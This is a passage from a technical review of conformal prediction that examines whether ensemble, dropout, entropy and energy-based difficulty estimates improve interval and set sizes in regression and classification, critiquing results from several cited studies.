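Nava and colleagues built the method for a tool that searches for better product designs, which may be unlike any the manufacturer has tested. They expect dropout to give wider intervals for such designs. But *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that dropout intervals were among the narrowest of the methods compared on molecules chosen to have different core structures from the training molecules. It attributes this partly to dropout estimating low uncertainty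 even on unfamiliar inputs. Calibrating on familiar examples wouldn't solve this, because a single threshold widens the intervals for familiar and unfamiliar inputs by the same factor.

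## Does disagreement between models predict the size of the error?

Ensemble spread and dropout spread are useful difficulty estimates only if predictions differ more where errors are larger. That relationship holds only partly, because errors have more than one source and disagreement mainly reflects one of them.

### Noise and lack of data

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome. Two journeys with the same route, start time and weather can take different amounts of time, and a model given only those inputs can't predict the difference, however much data it is trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true average, usually because there are few similar training examples, and more data reduces it.

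The expected squared error at an input is the sum of three parts:

noise variance + variance of the prediction between training sets + bias²

Expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, the variance of predictions across training samples, and the squared bias. The noise variance is aleatoric and the other two are epistemic. Models trained on different samples disagree because of the prediction variance. Their disagreement doesn't reflect noise in the new outcome, which doesn't affect their predictions, or bias, which they all share.

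The boundary depends on what the model knows. With live traffic data, for example, some of the noise in journey times would become predictable.

An ensemble of mean-variance networks, each of which outputs a prediction f_m(x) and a variance σ_m²(x), estimates both kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average of σ_m²(x) + variance of f_m(x) between networks

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) compares disagreement with learned variance as predictors of the error in molecular energies. A quantum-chemistry calculation always gives the same energy for the same arrangement of atoms, so the labels had no noise, yet the networks still learned a variance. This variance reflected errors that training had not removed, so the "aleatoric" term isn't always irreducible. In networks trained only on the most accurate labels,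 disagreement ranked the errors less well than the learned variance did on all four test sets. In networks first pretrained on less accurate labels, it did at least as well on three of the four.

### Equal disagreement, unequal errors

Suppose a model predicts the average training label in each of two regions. The quiet region has 100 training points and label noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noisy region has 1,600 points and noise with a standard deviation of 4. The average of n labels has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is 0.1 in both regions (1/10 and 4/40). Models trained on fresh samples would therefore disagree equally in both regions, although typical errors are about 1 in the quiet region and 4 in the noisy one.

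Dividing every error by 0.1 doesn't change the intervals. If new inputs fall equally often in each region, every interval is 10.25 wide and coverage in the noisy region is only 80%, the same as with plain scores in the earlier two-group example.

Other amounts of data give other ratios:

| Quiet points | Noisy points | Quiet spread | Noisy spread | Noisy width ÷ quiet width | Ratio of typical errors |
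|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 6,400 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 |

Disagreement between models gives the right ratio when both regions have the same number of points. With 6,400 noisy points, the noisy inputs get the narrower intervals, and the average width rises from 10.25 to 15.4.

### Why fully grown trees can track noise

The region model averages all the labels in a region, so more data makes its predictions more stable. A fully grown decision tree with one training example in each leaf predicts that example's label, including its noise. A tree grown on a different sample may predict a neighbour's label. The trees' predictions therefore vary roughly as much as individual labels do, whether the region has 100 points or 1,600.

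We can calculate the disagreement for a simpler model that copies the label of the nearest training example. If we train many copies on random samples drawn with replacement, about 63% of them use the nearest example, 23% the second nearest and 9% the third. Where the true average is flat, the spread of their predictions is typically about 0.73σ, or 0.73 in the quiet region and 2.9 in the noisy one, which is the correct ratio of four. But each estimate depends mostly on two or three labels, so it is very noisy. The trees in a random forest also differ in which features they consider, which brings in more neighbours and makes the spread more stable.

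A neural network that avoids overfitting behaves more like the region average. Each prediction draws on many labels, so much of their noise cancels out and doesn't add to the disagreement between networks. Networks trained on the same examples also share the same noisy labels, which tend to move their predictions in the same direction. Dropout runs use a single set of fitted weights, so the labels don't vary between runs. This may be why Cortés-Ciriano and Bender found that dropout spread tracked errors less well than forest spread.

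### Errors that every model makes

Disagreement also doesn't reflect errors that the models share. The threshold corrects for these errors only if they make the spread too small by the same factor for every input.

In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten neural networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The standard deviation of the errors was about 2.1 times what the spread of the networks' predictions implied at the lowest predicted flows, and 4.3 times in the highest tenth. One likely reason is that all ten networks used the same rainfall and temperature data, including any mistakes in it.

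A single threshold can't correct both factors. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the factor is 4.3 on the tenth of days with high flow and 2.1 on the rest. Calibrating for 90% coverage overall would then give about 62% coverage on the high-flow days and 93% on the others.

Gallant and Wilson also report a factor of 18 on days when the river exceeded its highest flow in the training period. This figure is harder to interpret because they selected those days for their high actual flow, which tends to favor days when the prediction was too low. Flow measurements are also less reliable at such extremes.

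Below the highest tenth, the errors grew roughly as the spread to the power of 1.3, so doubling the spread went with errors about 2.5 times as large. Dividing the scores by the spread raised to that power would therefore fit these data better than dividing by the spread itself, but finding the right power requires held-out errors.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a more extreme mismatch in an ensemble of five networks that predicts a four-legged robot's movements step by step. After 100 steps, the spread of the predictions ranked the errors very well, but the true value was within one spread of the average prediction only 4.6% of the time. If the errors were normal and the spread equalled their standard deviation, it would be 68%. The networks share most of their layers, so the spread can't reflect anything those layers miss. The software also feeds the average prediction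 back to all five networks after each step, which stops them from drifting apart as errors build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the 4.6% rose to 33%.

### How strong is the correlation?

The usual test is the rank correlation between the spread of the models' predictions and the absolute error. It is 1 if the inputs have the same order on both measures and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Even a perfect difficulty estimate scores far below 1. As *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) points out, a model can have a small error by chance on an input where it is very uncertain.

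In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested how well even the true standard deviation predicts the size of an error, by drawing errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations. The rank correlation between the standard deviation and the absolute error was only 0.55. It fell to 0.31 when the largest standard deviation was three times the smallest, a ratio they consider realistic for chemical data.

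They then tested nine random forests that predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat compared with water. The correlations between forest spread and error were 0.10 to 0.14. They would have been 0.18 to 0.21 if the spreads had been correct standard deviations, so the spread was a weaker guide to error than it should have been, but it still had some use. For the forest trained on 150,000 molecules, typical errors were almost twice as large in the group with the highest spreads as in the group with the lowest.

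*TACK* (2026), which predicts how strongly drugs make cells break down a target protein, reports correlations between disagreement and error size of 0.36 for a plain average of all its models and 0.21 for a weighted selection. Singh's correlation of 0.90 is well above the limit for single normal errors, probably because the robot's state has 45 dimensions, so each of his errors combines many measurements whose random variations partly cancel.

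Grouping inputs also inflates the correlation between spread and error, as Cortés-Ciriano and Bender warn. Researchers often sort the test inputs by spread, divide them into bins and plot the average error in each bin. This can produce a nearly straight line even where individual errors are hard to predict.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the errors are normal, their standard deviations range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and each bin holds 250 inputs. The table shows the ordinary correlation between σ̂ and the absolute error:

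| Difficulty estimate | Single errors | Bin averages |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Explains a quarter of the variance in σ | 0.17 | 0.94 |

Binning averages out most of the random variation in the errors, so it makes a weak estimate look almost as good as a perfect one. A binned plot is still useful for checking whether the ratios between the estimates are right, which a rank correlation can't show. For example, σ̂ and σ̂² have the same rank correlation with the error but give different intervals.

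In the bins of Rasmussen and colleagues, the typical error of the largest forest was about 0.23 + 0.69 × spread, so low spreads were too low relative to high ones. Spread + 0.33 is proportional to this line, which is another argument for adding a constant β to the spread before dividing by it. Noise in the spread alone can flatten the line in this way, because an unusually low spread is often low by chance. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) found the same flattening in weather forecasts, including simulations in which the forecasting model was perfect.

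A spread can also do well in these tests without adding much information. In the river study, predicted flow alone ranked the errors almost as well as the spread of ten networks, because larger flows had larger errors. A simple difficulty estimate like this is worth trying before training an ensemble.

### Adding epistemic uncertainty to a noise estimate

A noise estimate can miss the error caused by a lack of data, just as disagreement between models misses noise. If the quiet region had only two training points, the estimated average would have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the total error would have a standard deviation of 1.22. A 90% interval based on the noise alone would then cover only 82% of outcomes. With 100 points, it would cover 89.8%, so in this simple case epistemic uncertainty matters only where data are very sparse. It can matter more for a flexible model fitted to a complicated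 pattern.

*Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Rossellini, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of a medical study with few patients from some group. Outcomes in that group may vary little, but the model's estimate of the typical outcome may still be uncertain.

Conformalized quantile regression adjusts its low and high quantile estimates by the same amount at every input. Rossellini and colleagues argue that the gap between the quantiles already accounts for noise, so the adjustment should depend on how uncertain the quantile estimates are. Their method, UACQR, has two versions, both of which use an ensemble of quantile models:

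- UACQR-S moves each end by t times the standard deviation of its estimates across the ensemble. It scales only the adjustment, not the whole interval.
- UACQR-P sorts the ensemble's estimates for each end and uses calibration to choose how extreme an estimate to take. If even the most extreme ones cover too little, the interval becomes infinite.

In a simulation with 100 examples, the data were sparse near x = 0 and the average outcome changed rapidly there. The ordinary method covered far too few outcomes in that region, while both versions of UACQR stayed close to 90% coverage across the whole range. On nine real datasets, with quantile forests as the base model, UACQR-S did about the same as the ordinary method. The forests already had nearly the right coverage, so there was little adjustment to scale.

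UACQR-P had the lowest (best) interval score on seven of the nine datasets, where its scores were 1% to 9% lower than the ordinary method's. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss. At 90% target coverage, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the interval.

A score based on the error of an average prediction has no quantile gap to account for noise. Rossellini and colleagues note that the best difficulty estimate may then need to reflect both noise in the data and uncertainty about the model.

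### EPICSCORE

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, propose a method that can start from any nonconformity score s(x, y):

1. Split the calibration set in two.
2. On one part, D, fit a Bayesian model of how the score is distributed at each input. Averaging over all the versions of the model that fit D gives F(s | x, D), the predicted probability that the score at x is at most s.
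3. Use this probability as the new score: s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x, D).
4. Find the threshold q for s′ on the other part, and include every answer with s′(x, y) ≤ q.

An error of 3 might be at the 60th percentile for one input and the 99th for another, which gives new scores of 0.60 and 0.99. Where D has few examples, the model's estimate of the distribution is uncertain, so F rises more slowly and the interval is wider.

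If the original score is |y − g(x)|, where g(x) is the prediction, and the model describes it by a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the interval is

g(x) ± (μ(x) + cσ(x))

with the same constant c for all inputs. Cabezas and colleagues instead give this special case as the score |y − g(x) − μ(x)| / σ(x), which is a normalised score with a shifted centre. That score makes sense if μ(x) and σ(x) describe the signed error, y − g(x), because subtracting μ(x) then corrects a bias. If they describe the absolute error, it would shift the interval upwards by the typical error size for no reason.

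If the model can learn the true distribution of the scores at each input, F approaches that distribution as D grows, and the epistemic part disappears. The new score is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whether the input is easy or hard. The threshold and the coverage at every input both approach 1 − α.

Cabezas and colleagues compared methods on 13 datasets at 90% target coverage, with 50 random splits each. Their most successful version used a network that outputs a mixture of normal distributions, with Monte Carlo dropout for the epistemic part. The table gives the change in interval score compared with plain absolute errors on eight of the datasets:

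| Dataset | Normalised score with an error model | EPICSCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | −16% | −32% |
| House prices | −23% | −27% |
| Superconductors | −19% | −22% |
| Wave energy | −13% | −21% |
| Bike rentals | −14% | −16% |
| Concrete strength | +6% | −6% |
| Red wine quality | +6% | −4% |
| School test scores | +23% | +1% |

EPICSCORE beat the plain score on 12 of the 13 datasets. It also beat the normalised score on 12 and tied with it on the other. All methods had average coverage close to 90%.

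But these results don't show that the epistemic part caused the gains. The normalised score used an error model fitted to training errors, which are a poor guide to difficulty, while EPICSCORE learned from held-out errors. A fairer test would fit one mixture network to the held-out errors and compare its scores with and without dropout at prediction time.

EPICSCORE also did well when it started from quantile regression, with lower interval scores than the ordinary conformal method on 11 of the 13 datasets. In the same comparison, UACQR-P had the worst score of all seven methods on 12 datasets. One of these was bike rentals, where it had been the best method in Rossellini and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used quantile forests as the base model, while this comparison used boosted trees, so UACQR-P's success may depend heavily on the ensemble it uses.

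### CLEAR

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, weight the two kinds of uncertainty separately. If a(x) is a noise estimate and e(x) comes from disagreement, the interval is

f(x) ± (γ₁a(x) + γ₂e(x))

With λ = γ₂/γ₁, this is a normalised score with σ̂(x) = a(x) + λe(x) and threshold γ₁. (The full method allows different values above and below the prediction.) CLEAR tries over 4,000 values of λ from 0 to 100 and keeps the one with the best interval score on held-out data. The main experiments used the same data to choose λ and to set the threshold, which weakens the coverage guarantee. A stricter version uses separate data for each step.

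CLEAR estimated noise with quantile models fitted to the errors of the main prediction, and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among 100 models trained on resampled data. On 17 datasets at 95% target coverage, intervals based on disagreement alone were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and those from ordinary quantile regression were 28.3% wider. Intervals from the improved noise estimate alone were only 3% wider, so most of the gain over quantile regression came from estimating noise better, not from adding disagreement.

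Azizi and colleagues also combined a deep ensemble with a neural network that estimates quantiles. CLEAR's intervals were 28% narrower than the calibrated ensemble's and 13% narrower than the calibrated quantile network's. In the experiments with neural networks and with resampled models, disagreement was more useful when added to a good noise estimate than when used in place of one.

The best weight varied widely on a dataset of house prices in Ames, Iowa:

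| Features | Training data | λ | Epistemic part ÷ aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| All | All | 14.45 | 7.7 |
| All | Half | 17.97 | 14 |
| All | A fifth | 100 | 250 |

With only two features, much of the variation in price looks like noise, and CLEAR relied almost entirely on the noise estimate. With all the features and less data, it relied more on disagreement, as expected. But λ = 100 is the largest value allowed, and a ratio of 250 would mean that house prices have almost no noise. More likely, the noise estimate had become unreliable with so little data, and CLEAR reduced its weight for that reason.

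## How does the scaling work for classification?

A classifier chooses among labels, so there is no distance between prediction and truth to use as a score. Instead, the nonconformity score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. A neural network first computes one number for each of the K labels, known as a logit, z_k(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

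p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

Softmax probabilities are often wrong. For example, when a network gives a label a probability of 99%, it may be right far less than 99% of the time. Many methods divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

The simplest score is one minus the label's probability, 1 − p_y(x). If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. It is the label version of the density rule that Tibshirani and colleagues proved, and is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) adds that it can return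 empty sets when the model is very uncertain. For example, if six labels have a probability of 0.15 each and a seventh has 0.10, none reaches 0.20, so the set is empty.

Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès introduced a cumulative score in 2020, under the name adaptive prediction sets (APS). It adds up the probabilities of all the labels that the model ranks above y, plus a random share of y's own probability:

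s(x, y) = Σ p_k(x) over labels with p_k(x) > p_y(x) + u · p_y(x)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. If we set u to 1 for simplicity, the seven labels in the example score 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. A threshold of 0.95 then admits six of them, whereas the simpler score admitted none.

### What is left for scaling to do?

In regression with absolute errors, all the variation in interval width comes from the difficulty estimate. In classification, the label scores already give some inputs larger prediction sets than others, because the predicted probabilities differ between inputs.

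If the classifier's probabilities were correct, the cumulative score would need no scaling. Suppose an image has two possible labels with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In 70% of cases the first label is right, and the score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.7. In the other 30% the second label is right, and the score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.7 and 1. The score is therefore equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the same is true for every other image. A threshold of 0.90 would cover 90% of cases at every input, and raising it for some inputs and lowering it for others would move their coverage away from 90%.

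Scaling can therefore help only if the probabilities are wrong for some inputs and the difficulty estimate identifies those inputs. Its role is narrower than in regression but still matters, because neural networks are often overconfident and can give a high probability to some label even for an image unlike anything in the training data.

### A separate threshold for each input

The normalised score for labels is s(x, y)/σ̂(x), so the prediction set contains every label with s(x, y) ≤ q · σ̂(x). This is equivalent to keeping the original score and giving each input its own threshold. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, prove this equivalence for any positive scaling factor. We still have to find q from the scaled calibration scores, because scaling changes their order.

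Suppose the three most probable labels have cumulative scores of 0.70, 0.92 and 0.99, and the recalibrated threshold q is 0.95:

| Difficulty estimate | Threshold for this input | Labels admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | The first |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | The first two |
| 1.1 | 1.045 | All three |

Raising the difficulty estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 would widen a regression interval by 22%. Here it raises the threshold from 0.855 to 1.045, which expands the set from one label to all three. A cumulative score can't exceed 1, so any threshold above 1 includes every label, even on a task with 1,000 labels. If the probabilities had been correct, the input with a threshold of 0.855 would have only 85.5% coverage and the one with 1.045 would have 100%.

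With scaling, the choice of zero point also makes a large difference. Without scaling, the simpler score can be either 1 − p or −p, because both put the labels in the same order. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a minimum probability of 0.10, and an input has a difficulty estimate of 1.2. With 1 − p, scaling raises the threshold from 0.90 to 1.08, which admits every label. With −p, a cautious version of scaling divides the minimum probability by 1.2, lowering it to 0.083, which may add a label or two.

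### Entropy reweighting

Luo and Colombo (2024), in *Entropy Reweighted Conformal Classification*, set out to carry the normalised regression score over to labels. They wanted a difficulty estimate from the classifier itself, since a separate error model could be badly specified. They chose the entropy of its probabilities,

H(x) = −Σ p_k(x) log p_k(x)

which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely.

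Their method does not divide the score by the entropy, however. It divides the logits:

1. Compute the probabilities and their entropy H(x) for each input.
2. Divide every logit by H(x) · T, where T is a temperature chosen to make the sets small.
3. Apply softmax again to get new probabilities.
4. Compute the cumulative score from these and calibrate as usual.

So each input gets its own temperature. The table shows the effect on two inputs with three labels, whose logits are 6, 1 and 0 for the confident one and 2, 1 and 0 for the uncertain one:

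| | Entropy | Original probabilities | Reweighted, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.06 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% | 100.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Uncertain | 0.83 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 41.6%, 32.7%, 25.7% |

Scaling keeps the labels in the same order but makes confident predictions more confident and uncertain ones less confident. This exaggerates differences in confidence that were already in the probabilities. When the network is confidently wrong, the entropy is low, so it can't reveal the error.

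When the network is certain but wrong, reweighting makes the true label harder to include. The incorrect label is ranked first, and its score hardly changes (from 0.991u to u in the example), while the scores of all the other labels, including the true one, rise to almost exactly 1. This conflicts with Luo and Colombo's explanation of the method's success, which is that reweighting raises the incorrect label's score in such cases and makes that label harder to include.

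They tested the method on two text datasets and two image datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), with ten random splits and target coverages from 90% to 99%. They report a significant improvement in efficiency in the abstract, but call the method "competitive" with APS, RAPS and a related score when discussing the results. Most of the results are in plots, and all four tasks are fairly easy. They reuse the data for choosing T when they compute the final threshold, which weakens the coverage guarantee. The printed algorithm also mistakenly keeps labels that score at or above the threshold instead of those at or below it.

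### Scaling by energy

Akhavan Attar and colleagues also take their difficulty estimate from the classifier, but they look for information that softmax throws away. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities can't show whether the logits are high or low overall. The Helmholtz free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics, does depend on their level:

F(x) = −τ log Σ exp(z_k(x)/τ)

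The constant τ is another temperature. When τ is small, −F(x) is close to the largest logit, and it never exceeds that logit by more than τ log K. A high −F(x) therefore means that at least one label has strong support. The scaled score is

s(x, y) × (1/b) log(1 + exp(−bF(x)))

The second factor is close to −F(x) when −F(x) is well above zero, and it stays positive when −F(x) is negative. They set b to 1 and found that larger values made little difference. Multiplying the score by this factor is the same as dividing it by a difficulty estimate equal to the factor's reciprocal, so the threshold is lower for familiar inputs and higher for unfamiliar ones.

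Two images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures with 100 labels, illustrate this. The network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for one image and 0.998 for the other. It was right about the first, but for the second it ranked the true label 27th. −F(x) was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second, so the second gets a threshold 2.3 times as high.

The theory behind this is weaker than the example. One proposition shows that free energy measures how unlikely an input is, but only under a probability density that the paper defines from the free energy itself. According to a theorem, average −F(x) falls as the true label's rank gets worse. The proof assumes that a well-trained network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and it doesn't compare different kinds of wrong predictions.

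The strength of the scaling also depends on an arbitrary constant. If we added 100 to every logit on every image, the probabilities and the usual training loss would not change, but the ratio between the two thresholds would drop from 2.3 to 1.2. A large τ has a similar effect, because it adds about τ log K to every −F(x). Akhavan Attar and colleagues tuned τ over a wide range and found that the method behaves like the unscaled score when τ is large. τ plays much the same role as the constant β in regression.

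### Smaller sets, mostly at high coverage

The main experiments used CIFAR-100 and two larger image datasets, ImageNet (1,000 labels) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). The table gives the average number of labels per set without and with energy scaling, over ten trials. Coverage was on target throughout.

| Dataset | Score | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cumulative (APS) | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.91 → 6.49 | 13.29 → 11.48 | 25.79 → 22.90 |
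| CIFAR-100 | One minus probability | 2.54 → 2.52 | 5.26 → 5.21 | 9.50 → 9.09 | 21.14 → 20.65 |
| ImageNet | Cumulative (APS) | 1.60 → 1.66 | 3.99 → 3.84 | 11.72 → 10.11 | 39.08 → 32.93 |
| ImageNet | One minus probability | 1.49 → 1.48 | 2.68 → 2.68 | 5.48 → 5.42 | 14.79 → 13.89 |
| Places365 | Cumulative (APS) | 7.56 → 7.11 | 14.28 → 12.98 | 24.92 → 22.32 | 46.81 → 40.73 |
| Places365 | One minus probability | 6.21 → 6.19 | 11.36 → 11.11 | 19.55 → 19.28 | 37.12 → 35.28 |

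Energy scaling made the cumulative score's prediction sets on ImageNet 16% smaller at 99% target coverage. At 90% it made them 4% larger, although another table in the same paper gives nearly equal sizes, 1.605 and 1.599 labels, for what looks like the same comparison. Either way, scaling brought no real benefit at 90% on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. On Places365, where the sets are larger before scaling, it made them smaller at every coverage level.

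The gains also depended on the network. Across 16 networks on ImageNet at 95% coverage, the average APS set shrank from 7.98 labels to 6.87. The least accurate network, a small one designed for phones, improved most, from 19.17 labels to 14.79. For two of the more accurate networks, the sets grew slightly, from 2.79 labels to 2.81 and from 3.36 to 3.38.

In the same table, the plain, unscaled score of one minus the probability gave smaller sets than the energy-scaled cumulative score in all 12 combinations of dataset and target coverage, though Akhavan Attar and colleagues don't emphasize this. At 99% coverage on ImageNet, it needed 14.79 labels, less than half as many as the energy-scaled score. They also scaled RAPS and SAPS. SAPS is similar to RAPS but replaces the sum of probabilities with the top probability plus a penalty for each further rank. Neither scaled score beat the plain score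 in any of the 12 combinations.

People usually accept the larger sets of a cumulative score because they expect it to adapt better. Akhavan Attar and colleagues indeed describe one minus the probability as non-adaptive, with sets of similar size whatever the difficulty. Their own results show the opposite. They sorted 20,000 ImageNet images by the rank that the network gave to the true label, and at 99% target coverage the average set sizes were:

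| Rank of the true label | Images | Plain APS | APS with energy | Plain one minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,990 | 39.1 | 32.3 | 10.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,547 | 38.4 | 35.0 | 21.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 638 | 37.9 | 36.5 | 32.1 |
| 7 to 10 | 306 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| 11 to 100 | 453 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 46.9 |

Plain APS gave all images almost the same number of labels, with slightly more for the easy ones. One possible cause is the softmax temperature, which Akhavan Attar and colleagues tuned for each method. A high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the cumulative score depends almost entirely on a label's rank.

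Plain RAPS also gave about 37 labels to every group. Its score includes a penalty of 0.2 for each rank after the second. The probabilities add at most 1 to the score, only as much as the penalty for five ranks, so the set size can't vary much from 37.

Energy scaling restored some of the variation that these scores had lost, almost entirely by shortening the sets for easy images. The sets for the hardest images grew by less than one label on average, and their coverage didn't improve. When the true label ranked 11th to 100th, coverage was 76% with or without energy scaling. The plain score, one minus the probability, covered about 75% of these images while using far fewer labels on the easy ones. Neither version of APS included the true label for any of the 66 images where it ranked below 100th.

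Scaling the one-minus-probability score gave the smallest sets of all, but the improvement was only 6% at 99% coverage on ImageNet and 2% on CIFAR-100. The scaled version uses −p, for the reason given above. Scaling by energy helped less when the starting score was better.

### Rare classes, unfamiliar images and the worst regions

A network trained on few examples of a class tends to be less confident about it. Akhavan Attar and colleagues expected energy to pick this up and enlarge the sets for rare classes. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had fewer images, then calibrated and tested on balanced data. At 95% target coverage, the average set sizes were:

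| Training images in the rarest class, relative to the commonest | Plain APS | APS with energy | Plain one minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.91 | 6.49 | 5.26 |
| 61% | 17.22 | 13.30 | 12.98 |
| 37% | 25.59 | 21.44 | 20.75 |
| 14% | 45.76 | 42.36 | 42.03 |
| 5% | 44.45 | 42.40 | 41.79 |

The benefit rose from 6% to 23% under mild imbalance but fell back to 5% under severe imbalance, where rare classes most need help. The plain score, one minus the probability, again gave the smallest prediction sets in every row.

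In another test, the calibration and test data were meant to have the same imbalance as the training data. Under the most severe imbalance, at a 90% target, energy scaling made the APS score's sets smaller but did not make coverage more even across classes. Average coverage per class went from 88% to 87%. Overall coverage was only 84% to 85%, with and without energy scaling. It should have been close to 90% if the calibration and test images came from the same mixture, so these results need some caution.

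For unfamiliar images, they showed the CIFAR-100 network scenes from Places365. None of its 100 labels is treated as correct for these, so coverage means nothing here, and the hope is only that a large set will warn the user. At 90% target coverage, the average sizes were:

| Score | Familiar images, plain | Familiar, energy | Unfamiliar images, plain | Unfamiliar, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 3.16 | 6.18 | 86.76 |
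| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.70 | 5.53 |
| SAPS | 2.87 | 2.87 | 3.78 | 5.55 |

With APS, the set size clearly warns the user that an image is unfamiliar. With RAPS and SAPS, the user would see five or six labels instead of four and could easily mistake the image for an ordinary hard one. The difference probably arises because cumulative scores are limited to 1. Once an image's threshold exceeds 1, APS includes all 100 labels, while RAPS and SAPS add a penalty of 0.2 for each further label and so stop after a few more. At 95% target coverage, scaling by energy increased the average RAPS set size for unfamiliar images only from 8.95 to 9.05, but reduced it for familiar images from 8.17 to 6.18.

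They also looked for regions where coverage fails, using worst-slab coverage. For a given direction in the input space, this is the lowest coverage in any slice between two parallel planes that holds enough of the data. With 100 random directions on Places365 and a 95% target, worst-slab coverage was 94.9% for plain APS and 94.8% with energy scaling, while the sets shrank from 20.98 labels to 18.77. This is only limited reassurance, because the worst slice has almost exactly the target coverage even without scaling. Random slices therefore probably don't separate hard images from easy ones, and the test couldn't have shown much harm or benefit.

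### Dividing scores by entropy

Akhavan Attar and colleagues compared energy with entropy on ImageNet, using the same network. Dividing the APS score by the entropy raised the average set size from 1.605 to 2.159 labels at 90% target coverage, and from 4.007 to 4.990 at 95%. Scaling by energy instead gave average sizes of 1.599 and 3.842 at those two levels.

The problem is probably the same as in regression. Entropy gets very close to zero on confident predictions, and no constant was added to it. For two labels with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.008, compared with 0.69 for two equally likely labels. Dividing scores by entropy therefore gives the confident image a threshold almost 90 times lower, which may exclude even the top label. It also gives a confident mistake a very large calibration score. Free energy varies much less, differing by a factor of 2.3 between the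 two CIFAR-100 images.

The comparison shows that raw entropy is a poor denominator, but it doesn't test entropy reweighting. Luo and Colombo divide the logits, which keeps every cumulative score between 0 and 1 however small the entropy is.

### A direct test on 46 datasets

Calibrated Explanations' *Difficulty-Normalized Reject for Conformal Classification* tests dividing label scores by a difficulty estimate before calibration. Calibrated Explanations is a software library for explaining predictions. It accepts a prediction if the conformal set contains exactly one label, and rejects the case for a person to review if the set is empty or contains several labels.

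The developers tested the method on 46 datasets. Dividing the scores by estimated difficulty raised the share of rejected cases by about one percentage point, and the rejected cases had clearly higher difficulty estimates than before. That increase in difficulty is almost bound to happen when the score includes the difficulty estimate. It is more useful to check whether the accepted predictions are right more often.

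They mostly weren't. To make the comparison fair, the developers chose settings that rejected about the same share of cases with and without scaling. The changes in accuracy on the accepted cases were:

| Share rejected | Change in accuracy from scaling |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.12 percentage points |
| 20% | −0.29 |
| 30% | −0.70 |
| 40% | −0.89 |

At these matched settings, even the closer link between rejection and difficulty disappeared. The developers found the evidence mixed and kept the method as an experimental option instead of adding it to the library's standard scores. They also tried a version with an extra penalty meant to separate unfamiliar cases from ambiguous ones, and kept that experimental too.

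The library's existing indirect method uses the difficulty estimate to adjust the probabilities before computing ordinary scores. With the default score, this method did worse. It accepted 22.2 percentage points fewer cases and caught 11.5 points more of the errors, but accuracy on the accepted cases fell by 10.9 points. Rejecting more cases should normally raise accuracy on the rest, so the adjustment seems to have rejected many correct predictions.

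The summary doesn't name the difficulty estimate used for these results, so we can't tell whether a better one would have helped. But this is the broadest direct test of normalised label scores, and it showed no dependable benefit.

### Dropout and ensembles: averaging instead of dividing

Regression studies commonly divide the conformal score by the spread of predictions across an ensemble or dropout runs. Hardly any studies seem to do the same for classification. Akhavan Attar and colleagues cite earlier work on scaling by an error model and by dropout, but those studies, by Hernández-Hernández and colleagues and by Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, are about regression.

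One obstacle may be that there is no single spread to divide by. A regression ensemble has one standard deviation per input, but a classification ensemble with 1,000 labels has 1,000, and there has to be some rule for combining them. The spread of a probability also depends on its average, since a probability that averages 0.01 can't vary much without dropping below zero.

The nearest case is in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026), which runs a classifier 20 times with dropout on. One of its two scores for a label is

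−log( Σ p_t² / Σ p_t )

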